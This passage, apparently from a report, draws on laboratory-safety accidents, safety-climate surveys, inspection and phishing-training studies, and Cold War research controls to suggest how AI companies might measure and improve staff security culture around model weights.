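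The lack of a comparison group is the hardest problem to fix. All three CDC accidents happened in work that lacked an adequate written plan or procedure. How strongly this suggests that written plans prevent accidents depends on how many CDC experiments lacked one. If 80% did, all three accidents would lack one 51% of the time (0.8³) even if plans made no difference. If only 20% did, the chance would be 0.8%, and the pattern would be very hard to dismiss. Nobody reported the true figure, but it could well have been high, since the CDC did not require approval of whole study plans as late as December 2014.

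Investigators could collect some of this evidence while they are still on the scene. After the flu accident, CDC recommended testing the other cultures that the same scientist had prepared over the previous year, as well as what the influenza division had sent to other laboratories, to find more contaminated samples. Investigators could also have combined the results with the entry records to see whether rushed sessions produced contamination more often than unhurried ones. An AI company that finds a model on an unapproved machine could similarly check a random sample of other machines, including some from teams with a good reputation.

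## Surveys of safety culture among laboratory researchers

Accident investigators mostly see laboratories where something has gone wrong. Surveys also cover laboratories where nothing has gone wrong or nobody noticed a problem, and researchers can use them to ask a professor and a first-year student the same question. But surveys record only what people choose to say, and they miss anyone who does not reply.

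### Feeling safe

After Sheri Sangji's death, UCLA set up a Center for Laboratory Safety, which commissioned the first international survey of scientists' attitudes to safety at work. About 2,400 scientists answered nearly 100 questions. Scientific American's *Safety Survey Reveals Lab Risks*, a reprint of a *Nature* report from January 2013, reported the early results. About 86% thought their laboratory was a safe place to work, but just under half had suffered an injury. More than a quarter of junior researchers had hurt themselves without telling their supervisor.

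Those first two figures conflict less than they seem to, because most of the injuries were cuts and needle pricks, and some may have happened in earlier jobs. A person can therefore truthfully report both an injury and a safe laboratory. The answers about specific practices are more worrying. EHS Today reported that 54% did not always wear a laboratory coat, and that 40% had received no safety training on the specific agents or hazards they worked with, although 91% said they understood the minimum training requirements for their duties. In Lab News' *Are you safe in your lab?*, 40% of supervised respondents said their supervisor did not regularly check whether they were working safely.

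Almost two-thirds of the British scientists surveyed assessed risks on their organization's approved form, as their national safety regulator requires, compared with a quarter of the Americans. More than half of the Americans assessed risks informally. The legal requirement evidently leads more scientists to complete the forms, but that does not show that the forms prevent accidents. One respondent thought that extra paperwork made a laboratory less safe.

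Nobody can calculate a response rate for this survey, because the organizers e-mailed it to scientists registered on *Nature*'s website and to research leaders, and encouraged the leaders to pass it on. Safety specialists criticized this method at the time, and some thought the survey too broad to support definite conclusions. One of the organizers, BioRAFT, sells safety compliance software, so it had a commercial interest in finding a problem.

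*From Survey to Action* (2026) reports that 96% of 245 laboratory workers at a large American university called their laboratory safe, although 52% described its work as moderate or high risk. The paper suggests that people had come to see the risk as normal, as Diane Vaughan found NASA engineers had before the Challenger disaster. That is possible, but many respondents may have meant that good precautions made dangerous work safe. The response rate is also unclear, because the abstract gives 1,340 as the number of people who received the questionnaire, while the methods section gives it as the number who replied.

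A question that nearly everyone answers the same way gives managers little help in telling good laboratories from bad ones. In the 2026 survey, feeling safe was not significantly associated with experience, hours in the laboratory, training or even the level of risk, but faculty were more likely than graduate students to call their laboratory safe.

### What group leaders think they have said

The 2013 survey found a much wider gap between ranks. Among senior researchers, 94% thought their laboratory had appropriate safety measures, compared with 69% of juniors. Juniors were also more likely to say that somebody worked alone in the laboratory every day (about 40%, compared with 26% of seniors), probably in part because they were there to see it. More than half of the juniors spent over 40 hours a week at the bench, compared with a fifth of the seniors.

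The University of Maryland began looking at this gap in more detail in 2014. Its *Research Safety Survey* put 40 multiple-choice questions to PIs and to the students, postdocs and assistants who work in laboratories. It received replies from 81 PIs and 143 other researchers. Many of the questions were the same for both groups, and the table gives the share of positive answers to six of these, with a 95% interval for each gap between the groups, calculated from the number of replies.

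| Statement | PIs | Researchers | Gap in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The PI has set clear rules for working alone | 81% | 50% | 31 (19 to 43) |
| The PI gives feedback on people's safety | 75% | 45% | 30 (18 to 42) |
| New hazardous materials or procedures need prior approval | 92% | 68% | 24 (14 to 34) |
| The PI enforces the laboratory's safety rules | 91% | 69% | 22 (12 to 32) |
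| People can report unsafe conditions without fear of reprisal | 96% | 87% | 9 (2 to 16) |
| I wear the required protective equipment | 92% | 89% | 3 (−5 to 11) |

The two groups largely agree about goggles and gloves, which anyone can see, but often disagree about whether the PI has set rules and given feedback, where the gap is widest. Texas Tech had the same problem with its unwritten limit on explosives. Half of Maryland's PIs spent less than two hours a day in the laboratory, and 65% delegated at least some of their safety duties, so rules often reached researchers through someone else.

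The gap on prior approval matters because several of the accidents at the CDC and Texas Tech began when researchers changed a familiar procedure without asking anyone. If almost a third of researchers do not recognize an approval rule that their PIs believe in, the rule will not stop many such changes.

The gap has other possible explanations. PIs were rating themselves on most of these questions, and people rarely rate themselves badly. The replies were anonymous, so the university could not compare a PI's answers with those of the same PI's students. The survey reached an estimated 15–20% of PIs and only 4–7% of researchers. If careful PIs and unhappy students were the most likely to respond, a gap would appear even if every PI agreed with their own students about their laboratory. But the 2013 survey found a similar pattern in a very different sample, so selection bias is unlikely to explain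 the whole gap.

### Who hears about an accident

Safety staff have been surveyed less often than researchers. In June 2008, American biosafety professionals answered 51 questions about training and incident reporting in BSL-2 and BSL-3 laboratories. Nearly all of them said that scientists, staff and students had to take biosafety training, and three-quarters said that a safety professional explicitly told each new worker how to report an incident. Only half of the respondents with BSL-2 laboratories, and 59% of those with BSL-3 laboratories, said that cleaners and maintenance workers had to be trained.

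An AI company could easily make the same omission. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic overlooked the workers on its human-feedback platforms, and a survey of employees alone would miss them too.

Laboratory workers may not report accidents even when rules require it. For *Results of a 2020 Survey on Reporting Requirements and Practices*, Manheim surveyed biosafety officers through a professional mailing list and received 60 usable replies. Of these officers, 97% oversaw laboratories that required staff to report exposure to at least some pathogens, and 82% thought workers understood that reporting was important for their own safety. The same proportion thought something discouraged workers from reporting. Of those 49 officers, 29 mentioned loss of funding, 25 job loss, 25 the difficulty of reporting and 24 social pressure.

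About 63% of the officers said exposure reports did not usually leave the institution. Only two said the law required them to record near misses. One officer guessed that staff reported far fewer than 5% of near misses overall, but perhaps more than 95% of those involving the most dangerous pathogens. This is one person's impression, but it suggests that people report when they think the hazard is serious. An AI researcher who regards a misplaced model as untidy rather than dangerous would probably not report it.

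The response rate was about 8.7% on a conservative estimate, and no officer reported having a BSL-4 laboratory. Seven left that question blank, including the only two with more than 100 people working in BSL-3 laboratories. Manheim suspects that some of them concealed a BSL-4 laboratory, since there are so few that an anonymous answer could identify the institution. An industry-wide survey of the leading AI companies would have the same problem, because there are only a handful of them.

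Biosafety officers also cannot count accidents that nobody reports. Researchers at the Oswaldo Cruz Foundation in Brazil asked people who handle laboratory animals about their accidents and then checked the official records. The workers described 29 accidents, but *Evaluation of underreporting occupational accidents among workers who handle laboratory animals* found formal reports of only 16, which leaves 45% unreported. None of the five scratches that workers described appeared in the records. An anonymous questionnaire can therefore be more accurate than an official log, at least for minor accidents that people have no strong reason to hide.

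### Accidents get more thought than misuse

Most laboratory surveys cover only accidents. In *Unmet Expectations*, Greene, Relman and Palmer (2025) also asked about deliberate misuse, so theirs is one of the few surveys that bear directly on security. In early 2022 they contacted 347 life scientists at a prestigious American university, and 183 replied. They discarded 56 replies from people who had finished in under four minutes or failed an attention check, which left 127.

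Most participants answered questions about one of three risks, assigned at random: accidents, deliberate misuse of biological material from the laboratory, or publication of results that could help someone cause harm. They said how often they considered the risk in their own laboratory and how often a typical scientist in their field should consider it. This design measures people against their own standard rather than a safety office's.

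Most participants considered the risks of accidents and deliberate misuse less often than they thought a typical scientist should. For accidents, 7 of 25 met their own standard, and for misuse, only 2 of 31 did. Students, postdocs and staff most commonly answered that they had never, or almost never, considered misuse. The groups were small, so the difference between accidents and misuse could partly be chance, but there was a similar difference in training. While 70% of participants had attended training that was mainly about accidents, 13% had attended any about misuse.

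Most of the scientists did, however, accept some responsibility for considering these risks. Among those asked about misuse, 82% agreed at least slightly that considering it was unofficially their responsibility, compared with 71% for accidents. But they had hardly any routine for doing so. Laboratory meetings rarely covered the subject, and only seven participants thought that career pressures encouraged scientists to consider any of these risks. This fits James Reason's view that organizations should start with what people do rather than what they believe, since the scientists' beliefs were already fairly good.

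On a five-point scale, participants rated the burden of dealing with risky information at 2.4 when they were designing a project and 3.3 when they were writing it up. By then they have done the work and want to publish it. An AI company that wants to protect algorithmic secrets should therefore meet less resistance if it decides at the start of a project which results to keep secret than if it blocks a finished manuscript.

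Greene and colleagues studied one university, and nearly all their participants worked with organisms that pose little danger. Of the 91 who rated how much harm their laboratory could do if it were careless, 71 answered none or a small amount. People in a low-risk laboratory may be right to think about theft less often. That reason does not apply to staff who guard the weights of a leading AI model, so they might give better answers, but it would be a mistake to assume they would.

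### How to build a climate questionnaire

Researchers put a questionnaire through several checks to find out whether its average score measures safety culture.

Developers of safety climate surveys begin by writing more questions than they need and asking experts to judge them. *The biosafety incident response competence scale for clinical nursing staff* used 15 experts, and the index of agreement for individual questions ranged from 0.80 to 0.93. On the usual definition, between 12 and 14 of the 15 experts considered each question relevant. That scale measures nurses' competence rather than safety climate, but the procedure is much the same.

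The developers then give the questionnaire to a few hundred people and use exploratory factor analysis to find groups of questions whose answers rise and fall together. Each group is supposed to reflect one underlying attitude, or factor, and each question has a loading, which measures how closely its answers follow the factor. If two questions have nothing in common except one factor, the correlation between them should equal the product of their loadings. For example, loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 imply a correlation of 0.56.

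The developers then run a confirmatory factor analysis, in which they fix the groups in advance and test whether the correlations those groups imply match the answers of other respondents. The nursing scale had four factors, which its developers tested on 513 questionnaires. The results were respectable, though not outstanding. One standard measure of error was 0.072, where the conventional limit is 0.08, and a measure of fit was 0.94, where the minimum is 0.90.

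Mareedu (2021), in *Development and validation of biosafety climate scale*, used exploratory and confirmatory factor analysis to build a scale for biological laboratories at American public universities. The project also drew on interviews and a national survey of researchers and biosafety professionals. Factor analysis checks whether questions belong together. It cannot establish that laboratories with high scores have fewer infections, which would require comparing the scores with accidents or inspections.

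Cronbach's alpha, a common test of whether a survey's questions are consistent with each other, can be high even when the questions are only weakly correlated. For *k* questions with an average correlation of *r*, alpha is roughly *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). Twenty questions with an average correlation of only 0.2 therefore give 0.83, above the usual minimum of 0.7. Researchers can raise alpha by adding questions or by asking the same thing twice.

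The self-assessment framework on the US health department's website has not yet undergone such tests. An international working group on biosafety and biosecurity culture (2020) issued it as a working draft. Several US federal agencies took part, but the draft carries a disclaimer of any US government endorsement. Staff rate 80 statements, 20 each on management systems, behaviour, principles and beliefs. Ratings run from 1 for strong disagreement to 5 for strong agreement, with 0 for "not applicable" or "don't know". The assessor converts the total for each set into a percentage, which is coded red up to 40%, yellow up to 60% and green above that.

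This scoring has some strange effects. A respondent who knows nothing about a procedure lowers the score more than one who is sure it doesn't exist. A respondent who neither agrees nor disagrees with any of the statements scores 60%, at the edge of green. In the framework's example, a respondent with two answers in the zero column scores 57 out of 100, which is yellow. If the assessor leaves those two answers out, the score becomes 57 out of 90, or 63%, which is green.

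The draft also contains four pairs of nearly identical statements about management systems. The repetition looks like an editing mistake, although some questionnaires repeat questions on purpose to catch careless answers. The example respondent gives 4 to the statement that there is an up-to-date list of people with access to biological agents, and 2 to the same statement in a different word order. Another item asks whether respondents "won't not perform research without proper risk mitigation measures", so a careful reader who works safely ought to disagree with it.

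A more serious problem for anyone interested in security is that many statements combine it with safety, as in "unintentional and/or intentional release" or "biosafety and biosecurity". A laboratory that is excellent at preventing accidents but very bad at preventing theft could get a decent score, and nobody could tell whether respondents had safety or security in mind. Some items concern security alone. One is the statement that it is never appropriate to follow an authorized colleague into a restricted area, as CDC staff did before the anthrax accident. Another is about whether the organization has a programme against insider threats.

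The working group recommends combining the survey with records, interviews and observation, ideally under trained assessors, and calls the colours a starting point. Used this way, the framework is a reasonable list of topics to discuss, but an organization should not report the percentage score as a measurement.

An AI company could adapt such questions and draw on existing climate scales for norms other than physical safety. *Assessing the climate for research ethics in labs* describes a short scale that its developers tested on 570 postdocs. The wording should be specific to the work. Keiser and Payne (2018) found that laboratory-specific questions about safety climate had a small advantage over general ones, mostly where safety was less prominent in people's minds. Researchers seldom have theft in mind, so "My team would tell the security staff if someone had copied model weights to a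 laptop by mistake" is a better item than "My team takes security seriously". A separate item should cover deliberate copying.

### A 25-point gap at an AI company

There may be no published survey of security culture inside an AI company. Companies may run such surveys privately, and they have good reason to withhold the details, because a thief could use them to find teams that ignore the rules. The laboratory surveys can still help a manager interpret a company's internal survey.

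Suppose that a large AI company asks a random sample of its staff whether its precautions against the theft of model weights are adequate, and the answers match those in the 2013 survey. Of 40 senior staff, 94% say yes. Of 160 junior staff, 69% do. The gap is 25 points, and its standard error is

√(0.94 × 0.06 / 40 + 0.69 × 0.31 / 160) ≈ 0.052, or 5.2 points.

Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of about 10 points, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 15 to 35. A gap this size is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

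The interval is somewhat too narrow if colleagues influence each other. Suppose the juniors belong to 20 teams of eight, and the correlation between teammates' answers is 0.2. The effective sample size is then 160 divided by 1 + (8 − 1) × 0.2, or 2.4, so the 160 answers carry about as much information as 67 independent ones. The wider interval runs from 12 to 38 points, which still leaves a clear gap.

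The manager can conclude that junior and senior staff see the company's security differently, but not which group is right. Juniors may know about shared passwords and forgotten copies that their bosses never see, while seniors may know about monitoring that the company deliberately keeps quiet. Laboratory safety has no real equivalent of this hidden monitoring, because laboratories don't hide safety equipment from their staff. The sensible next step is to ask the juniors who said no what they had in mind, and then to check it.

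The survey also cannot identify a careless team. With eight people in a team, the margin of error on its score is around 30 points either way, and publishing results for so few people would make it easy to guess who had complained. This is a limitation because Zohar and Luria's work implies that differences between teams matter most. A company could ask the same questions every few months and pool the answers for each team, if the teams stay together long enough.

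Non-response can distort a survey's results more than chance does. Suppose the company had invited 400 juniors to get its 160 replies, about 110 of which were positive. The true figure for juniors would be 28% if all those who did not reply would have said no, and 88% if they would all have said yes. Neither extreme is likely, but narrowing the range requires information about the people who did not reply. Greene and colleagues thought their own non-respondents were probably less interested in risk than those who replied. At an AI company, people who are busy or who resent the security team could well be the ones who skip the survey.

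Faulconer, Dixon and colleagues (2020), in *Surveying the Safety Culture of Academic Laboratories*, received responses from 8 of the 52 PIs and laboratory supervisors they had identified at a private American university. The university had no list of who ran its laboratories, so the team had to contact 42 department heads and other administrators to find those 52. The lack of a list was arguably a more useful finding than anything in the eight responses. An AI company that tries to survey everyone with access to its model weights may similarly find that it doesn't know who they are.

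Even surveys on sensitive subjects can avoid low response rates. In 2024, 541 of 1,096 people on American biosafety contact lists answered a survey about research with potential for misuse, according to *Bridging biosafety and biosecurity gaps*. However, those people deal with the subject for a living, unlike most AI researchers.

Even if everyone responds to a survey, some staff may give the answers their employer wants, especially if they doubt that it is anonymous. A staff member who steals would presumably do the same. The outside panel at the CDC learned from its staff survey that people feared the consequences of reporting accidents, and people with that fear may not be candid in a questionnaire either.

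A company can avoid some of these problems by asking about events instead of opinions. It could ask staff anonymously how many times in the past month they had used a colleague's account or put a model on an unapproved machine, then compare the total with its access logs and incident reports. If staff admit to 30 such events and the security team has heard of 5, the reporting system is missing most of them. If the logs show 60, the survey has also missed at least half.

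## Field studies and experiments on changing behaviour

Staff can say in a questionnaire that they keep the laboratory door shut, but researchers have to observe them to find out whether they do. A few sociologists have spent years observing laboratory staff at American universities. Economists and computer scientists have compared workplaces or employees that received an intervention, such as an inspection or a training page, with others that did not.

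### What can go down the drain

In 1999 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) inspected a university with more than 500 laboratories and recorded over 3,000 violations. Nearly all were minor, and the inspectors were more troubled that they could not tell who was responsible for what. The university avoided a fine by promising to build a new safety management system, and it appointed coordinators in its academic departments to make the system work. *Governing the gap* (Huising and Silbey, 2011) followed these coordinators as part of a six-year field study and gives the university the pseudonym Eastern.

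The coordinators had little specialist training, and Eastern's older safety specialists ignored them as far as possible. Early on, a researcher asked them what could go down a laboratory sink. They asked scientists, specialists, facilities workers and even a coordinator's spouse, and got conflicting answers. Many scientists believed that equipment in the basement purified whatever they poured away. One old building had once had such equipment, and its scientists kept their habits when they moved to other buildings and taught them to younger colleagues.

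Habits can spread through an AI company in the same way. A team allowed to keep model weights on one isolated cluster may also keep them on the next cluster it uses, even though that one is not isolated.

The coordinators eventually had a sticker put above laboratory sinks, listing 11 categories of substance that could go down the drain. Everything else went into bottles for collection. The specialists objected that no single list could suit every laboratory and that such a cautious list would create unnecessary waste. The coordinators accepted both drawbacks because they wanted a rule that people could apply without calling a specialist.

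Huising and Silbey think this approach depends on a credible threat of outside inspection, staff with unscheduled time, and managers who leave them alone to investigate. The coordinators had only three duties with fixed dates. The EPA came back in the seventh year, accepted that people still sometimes broke some rules, and declared the university compliant.

That is a real achievement, but its cause is unclear. Eastern had also spent a lot of money and knew that the EPA would return. Huising and Silbey had no second university for comparison and did not measure what scientists poured away before and after the stickers went up.

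### The staff who collected the waste

In *To Hive or to Hold?*, Huising (2015) compared two teams of specialists at Eastern. Health physicists oversaw radioactive materials and biosafety officers oversaw biological ones. The teams had similar qualifications and duties, and 71 laboratories dealt with both teams because they used both kinds of material. Huising shadowed the teams five days a week for four months, returned several days a month for 22 months, and conducted 61 formal interviews.

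The health physicists did their own menial work. They delivered supplies, collected waste and checked each laboratory for contamination at least every two weeks. The biosafety officers reviewed research plans, left the waste to contractors and laboratory staff, and usually visited once a year. They read the scientists' papers and hoped to be treated as peers, but they knew much less than the health physicists about daily work at the bench. One biosafety officer told a student the wrong way to dispose of a needle contaminated with both blood and radioactive material.

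The health physicists and the biosafety officers both required researchers to keep laboratory doors closed, which one researcher said would mean getting up about 40 times a day. When a health physicist found a door open, he listened to the complaints, sympathized, repeated the rule, and checked again over the next two days. The biosafety officers reprimanded people at the annual inspection. Researchers complained about the biosafety rule to the department coordinators, who asked which regulation required it. The officers admitted that none did, and the university changed the policy and replaced the signs.

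Researchers raised seven complaints about the health physicists, who settled all of them within the laboratory. The biosafety officers settled only 2 of 13, and the other 11 reached managers, who took several tasks away from the officers. If the two teams had been equally good at settling complaints, a gap this large in the health physicists' favour would occur by chance about once in 2,000 times. However, the complaints concerned only two teams, which could have differed in other ways. For example, a health physicist can use a Geiger counter to prove on the spot that a container is contaminated.

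Huising counted complaints, but a laboratory that doesn't complain may still be breaking the rules. One health physicist explained that when you fix a problem in the laboratory, "no one complains, there is no record". Fixing problems this way is good for relations with researchers, but it deprives the organization of the information about small errors that James Reason wanted organizations to collect. The lack of a record is riskier still where theft is a concern, because a small lapse may turn out to be part of a theft. A security team could copy the frequent visits, practical help and private corrections, but it should record what it finds.

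### Rich laboratories and the third letter

In *Rank Has Its Privileges*, Basbug, Cavicchi and Silbey (2022) used inspection records to study which PIs ignore safety staff. The records came from a university in the eastern United States that had the same arrangement of departmental coordinators and may well be Eastern again. They cover 5,057 violations in 236 laboratories between 2006 and 2010. Each laboratory kept the same inspection team throughout, and all the coordinators used the same form, so changes of inspector cannot explain the results.

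Laboratories led by tenured professors had about 2.3 more violations a year than those led by untenured ones, against an average of 6.6. The gap grew to 2.9 after adjustment for the laboratory's size, publications and other characteristics, but disappeared when Basbug and colleagues also adjusted for research funding. They estimated that a laboratory with twice the funding had about half a violation more.

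The study also compared each laboratory's violations across years. In years when a laboratory was among the best-funded 5%, it had 5.6 more violations than in years when its funding was below the median. A simpler test of whether violations rose steadily with a laboratory's funding did not reach the usual threshold for statistical significance. These year-to-year comparisons did not adjust for changes in the number of staff. A laboratory with a new grant may hire people and buy chemicals, which gives inspectors more to find even if its PI is as careful as before. The records also count every violation equally, whether it is an untidy bench or mismanaged chemical waste.

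Basbug and colleagues' 105 interviews with safety staff make the argument about status more convincing, although they don't include the PIs' side. Staff described PIs denying that a rule mattered, disputing the finding or delegating the repair to a student. One PI whose laboratory had the same problems for several years said he had kept getting the findings but "didn't think they were important".

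After repeated failures, a PI received a third letter threatening to close the laboratory and notify any federal agency that funded it. According to the safety staff, this letter always got a positive response, although the university had closed laboratories for financial misconduct or scientific fraud but never for safety violations. One department head refused to take the compulsory online training until a coordinator sat beside him for two hours while he did it. He learned some things about chemical waste and suggested better ways to handle biological waste. Few safety offices could do this for everyone, but an AI company might do it for a handful of senior researchers with access to its most valuable models.

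Researchers also judge rules by whether they protect the research. *Co-opting regulation*, by Evans and Silbey, draws on 17 months in one bioscience laboratory. As Basbug and colleagues summarize it, the scientists followed legal rules without exception when a hazard threatened all of their bodies, the environment, their experiments and trust among colleagues, and decided case by case when it threatened only some of these. A security rule that also prevents colleagues from overwriting each other's files should therefore meet less resistance than one that only stops spies.

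### Government inspectors and injuries

Government inspectors tend to visit workplaces that have had accidents, so simply comparing inspected workplaces with uninspected ones can make inspections look useless or even harmful. *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014), which covers inspections by the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration, warns that even studies that try to match similar workplaces can be highly inaccurate for this reason.

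California's safety regulator chose some workplaces for inspection at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these with 409 similar workplaces that had not been chosen. Relative to the comparison group, injuries fell by 9.4% (95% interval about 2% to 18%) and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The study found no sign that inspected firms lost jobs or sales.

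The inspections were random, but the comparison was not fully random. A US Department of Labor review with the same title as the study explains that the researchers did not have the list from which the regulator had drawn its sample, so they had to pick comparison firms of the same kind in the same industry and region. Inspectors also had some discretion over whether to carry out an inspection. The department rated the evidence as moderate, but noted that injuries in the two groups had followed similar trends before the inspections.

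The same three economists, Johnson, Levine and Toffel, later studied a federal programme that allocated some inspections at random. In *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (2023), they found that each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over the next five years, a fall of 9%. They estimated that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by choosing the workplaces where inspections would prevent the most. Simply choosing those with the most expected injuries would have prevented nearly as many.

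The two studies agree, which is good evidence that inspections reduce injuries in dangerous workplaces. The California firms were in high-injury industries, and the federal programme targeted workplaces with two to four times the average American injury rate, according to Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*.

### Phishing training at a hospital system

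Phishing emails trick people into opening a harmful link or giving away a password. Many employers send their staff harmless imitations, and anyone who clicks lands on a page of advice. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of this training on 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health over eight monthly rounds in 2023. The health system randomly assigned staff to five groups. Four saw different kinds of training page after a click, while the fifth saw only an error message.

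Across the ten emails, the untrained group clicked about 14% of the time and the trained groups about 12%, a gap of 1.7 percentage points. In the statistical model, training reduced the odds of a click by 9.5% (interval 5% to 14%). The content of the email affected click rates far more than training did. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked on a link to update their Outlook password, but 30.8% clicked on one about a supposed change to the vacation policy. By the end of the study, 56% of staff had clicked at least once.

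The 1.7-point gap probably understates the training pages' effect on staff who saw them, because the trained groups included staff who had never clicked and so had received no training. If 30% of the trained groups had seen a page by a typical month, and the pages made no difference to anyone else, the effect on those 30% would be nearly 6 points. But over half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and staff completed only 24%.

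People who completed an interactive lesson had 19% lower odds of later clicking a phishing link than people who started one and didn't finish. Those who finished may simply have been more careful, but Ho and colleagues doubt that this is the whole explanation, because completing a static page of advice brought no such benefit.

Staff also had to take an annual security course that focused heavily on phishing. Ho and colleagues found that people who had taken it recently clicked on phishing links about as often as people who had taken it long ago. This is weaker evidence than the trial because nobody assigned the timing at random. Earlier research had led the team to expect a benefit that fades over a few months, and this finding counts against that. The comparison could not detect a small permanent benefit, since nearly everyone had taken the course at some point.

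Other trials have given mixed results. Ho and colleagues cite a 15-month experiment on 14,000 corporate employees in which trained staff did worse than untrained staff. In a smaller follow-up, training worked no better than an email warning of consequences for failing again, which suggests that the reminder mattered more than the lesson. *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, a 2026 paper on simulated phishing, cites a more favourable experiment with 355 students, faculty and staff at a university, in which mindfulness training reduced susceptibility more than extra training in rules did. The test came only ten days later, when people may still have remembered the training.

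*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) describes a longer programme that sent more than 13,000 simulated emails over 12 months, with a first round in January, before any compulsory training. The organizers divided staff into 30 random groups, partly to make it harder for colleagues to warn each other. Any fall in clicks from the January baseline could easily reflect a change of email rather than a change in behaviour. At UC San Diego Health, one email attracted 17 times as many clicks as another.

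### Login keys and other defaults

Ho's team concluded that employers should rely more on technical protection. HR Dive, a trade news site, reported that the team recommended two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password, and password managers that work only on the correct website. The phishing trial tested neither measure.

The case for password managers and hardware login keys rests mainly on how they work. A password manager compares a site's address with the one it has stored and does not offer the password if they differ. A hardware login key is a small device that signs each login request, and its signature is tied to the address of the site that asked. If an employee is fooled into using the key on a fake site, the real site will reject the signature, so the attacker gets nothing useful. A code that the employee types in is weaker because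 a fake site can pass it on to the real one within seconds.

Login keys do not stop a link from installing harmful software. They would not have stopped Linwei Ding, who had legitimate access to Google's documents, and they do little about permanent connections between accounts, like the one that helped Hacktron's researchers get into OpenAI's code. A better default for those cases is permission that expires unless somebody renews it. Staff may still copy files to a place where the default does not apply, so someone has to check for this.

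### Why a similar effect can look large or small

| Remedy | Study | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent visits and practical help | Huising | Two teams in the same 71 laboratories | 7 of 7 complaints settled locally, against 2 of 13 |
| Inspection by university staff | Basbug and colleagues | 236 laboratories with different funding | More violations in the best-funded laboratories |
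| Inspection by California | Levine and colleagues | 409 inspected workplaces and 409 matched ones | 9.4% fewer injuries |
| Federal inspection | Johnson and colleagues | Partly random allocation | 9% fewer serious injuries over five years |
| Advice after a phishing click | Ho and colleagues | Five random groups | 9.5% lower odds of clicking |

The inspections that reduced injuries and the phishing training that disappointed its evaluators had almost the same proportional effect. They differ in the harm done by the 90% of injuries and clicks that remain. Each injury harms someone separately, so preventing one in eleven is worthwhile, but a phishing attacker may need only one click. If an attacker emails 20 people and each has a 14% chance of clicking, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.86²⁰, or 95%. Training that lowers each person's chance to 12% reduces this only to 92%.

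The usual reason for preferring inspections and defaults to training is that training relies on people to recognize a danger while they are busy with something else. An inspector can make a manager repair a machine that endangers everyone who uses it, and a default protects people who aren't paying attention. The hospital staff who closed the advice within seconds fit this explanation. But the annual course suggests that making people finish their training doesn't solve the problem.

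Consequences may also matter. UC San Diego Health had assured its staff that clicking would not affect their jobs, whereas workplace regulators can fine employers. At the university that Basbug and colleagues studied, PIs who had ignored two letters responded to a third that threatened closure. This supports the prediction that organizations change when somebody can stop the work or withhold the money. But the health physicists at Eastern got researchers to close their doors mostly by visiting often and being useful. The injury studies also do not establish how much of the benefit came from fines and how much from advice.

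The evidence on defaults is the thinnest. Eastern's stickers made the right choice easier at the sink, but scientists could still ignore them. One researcher there asked for doors that shut automatically, which would have made most of the coaxing unnecessary. The theory that new tools change behaviour sooner than training does is only half tested here, because training did little but none of these experiments changed the tools.

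### From hospitals and factories to AI researchers

The click rates at UC San Diego Health could easily underestimate how often AI researchers would click on a state attacker's phishing emails. Researchers may recognize a clumsy email more often than hospital staff do, but a state attacker would not send a clumsy one. The health system sent the same few messages to thousands of people, while an intelligence service can study one researcher and write about a real conference or a colleague's unfinished paper. The difference between click rates of 1.8% and 30.8% suggests how much the subject of a message matters.

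The injury studies apply less well to the theft of model weights, because factory hazards stay where they are, while a thief can wait until the inspector has gone. Even if inspections did reduce theft by 9%, a company with a 10% chance of losing its weights would still have a 9.1% chance. An inspection helps much more if it leads the company to completely close an open route, such as a forgotten account.

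The finding about well-funded laboratories seems most relevant to companies that depend on a few highly paid researchers. Basbug and colleagues caution that private research firms may differ from universities. A company does not have to deal with tenure and can withdraw a researcher's access in minutes, but it is less certain that it would do so if a competitor were trying to hire that researcher.

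No AI company could repeat the injury studies with theft as the outcome. Researchers would need roughly 1,850 thefts in the uninspected group alone to have an 80% chance of detecting a 9% reduction at the usual standard of significance. They would have to measure something more common, such as unapproved copies of models on staff machines. If a new default cut the share of machines with such a copy from 20% to 10%, a trial with about 200 machines in each group would probably detect the change, though it would need somewhat more machines if teammates behave alike. Fewer stray copies would give a thief fewer places to look, but the trial would not measure how many thefts the new default had prevented.

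## Government security requirements imposed on universities

Governments mostly imposed stricter security on university scientists, who seldom asked for it, by making it a condition of keeping a dangerous organism or receiving a grant. Each mandate is a crude natural experiment because it changes the rules for some researchers, but not others, on a known date. Few people have measured the effect of these mandates on theft. American AI companies have mostly made voluntary security commitments to the White House, so universities have the longer record of what happens when governments require security.

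### How narrow a boundary to draw

In the early 1980s American officials feared that the Soviet Union was turning American science into weapons. A panel under Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, examined whether the government should restrict what scientists tell foreigners. Its report, the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), found that the Soviet Union had acquired a good deal of American technology, but very little of it through universities or open scientific communication. The panel recommended leaving university research entirely unrestricted unless it involved a technology that met all four of these conditions:

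1. It is developing rapidly, and basic science soon leads to applications.
2. It has direct military uses, or it has both civilian and military uses and involves production techniques.
3. Obtaining it would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term.
4. The United States is the only source, or any other source is a friendly country with equally secure controls.

The panel thought the government should consider classifying research it funded if the work would soon lead to military products. For a narrow "gray area" of work that met all four conditions but did not justify classification, the government could bar citizens of named countries from joining a project it funded. It could also request changes to a manuscript within 60 days, but it could not order them.

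The panel thought that American security depended more on staying ahead than on secrecy, and that controls would slow American scientists. It also doubted that controls could protect information for long, because it could leak in so many other ways. The government's list of militarily critical technologies ran to about 700 pages, and part of it was classified, so some of the people supposed to follow it could not read all of it.

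President Reagan adopted much of this approach in his 1985 directive NSDD-189, *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*. It defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly. Such research stays unrestricted as far as possible, and if national security requires control, the government has to classify the work. Agencies must consider whether to classify research before they fund it, so researchers know from the start whether they can publish. Greene and colleagues' survey suggests that scientists also find such decisions least burdensome at this stage.

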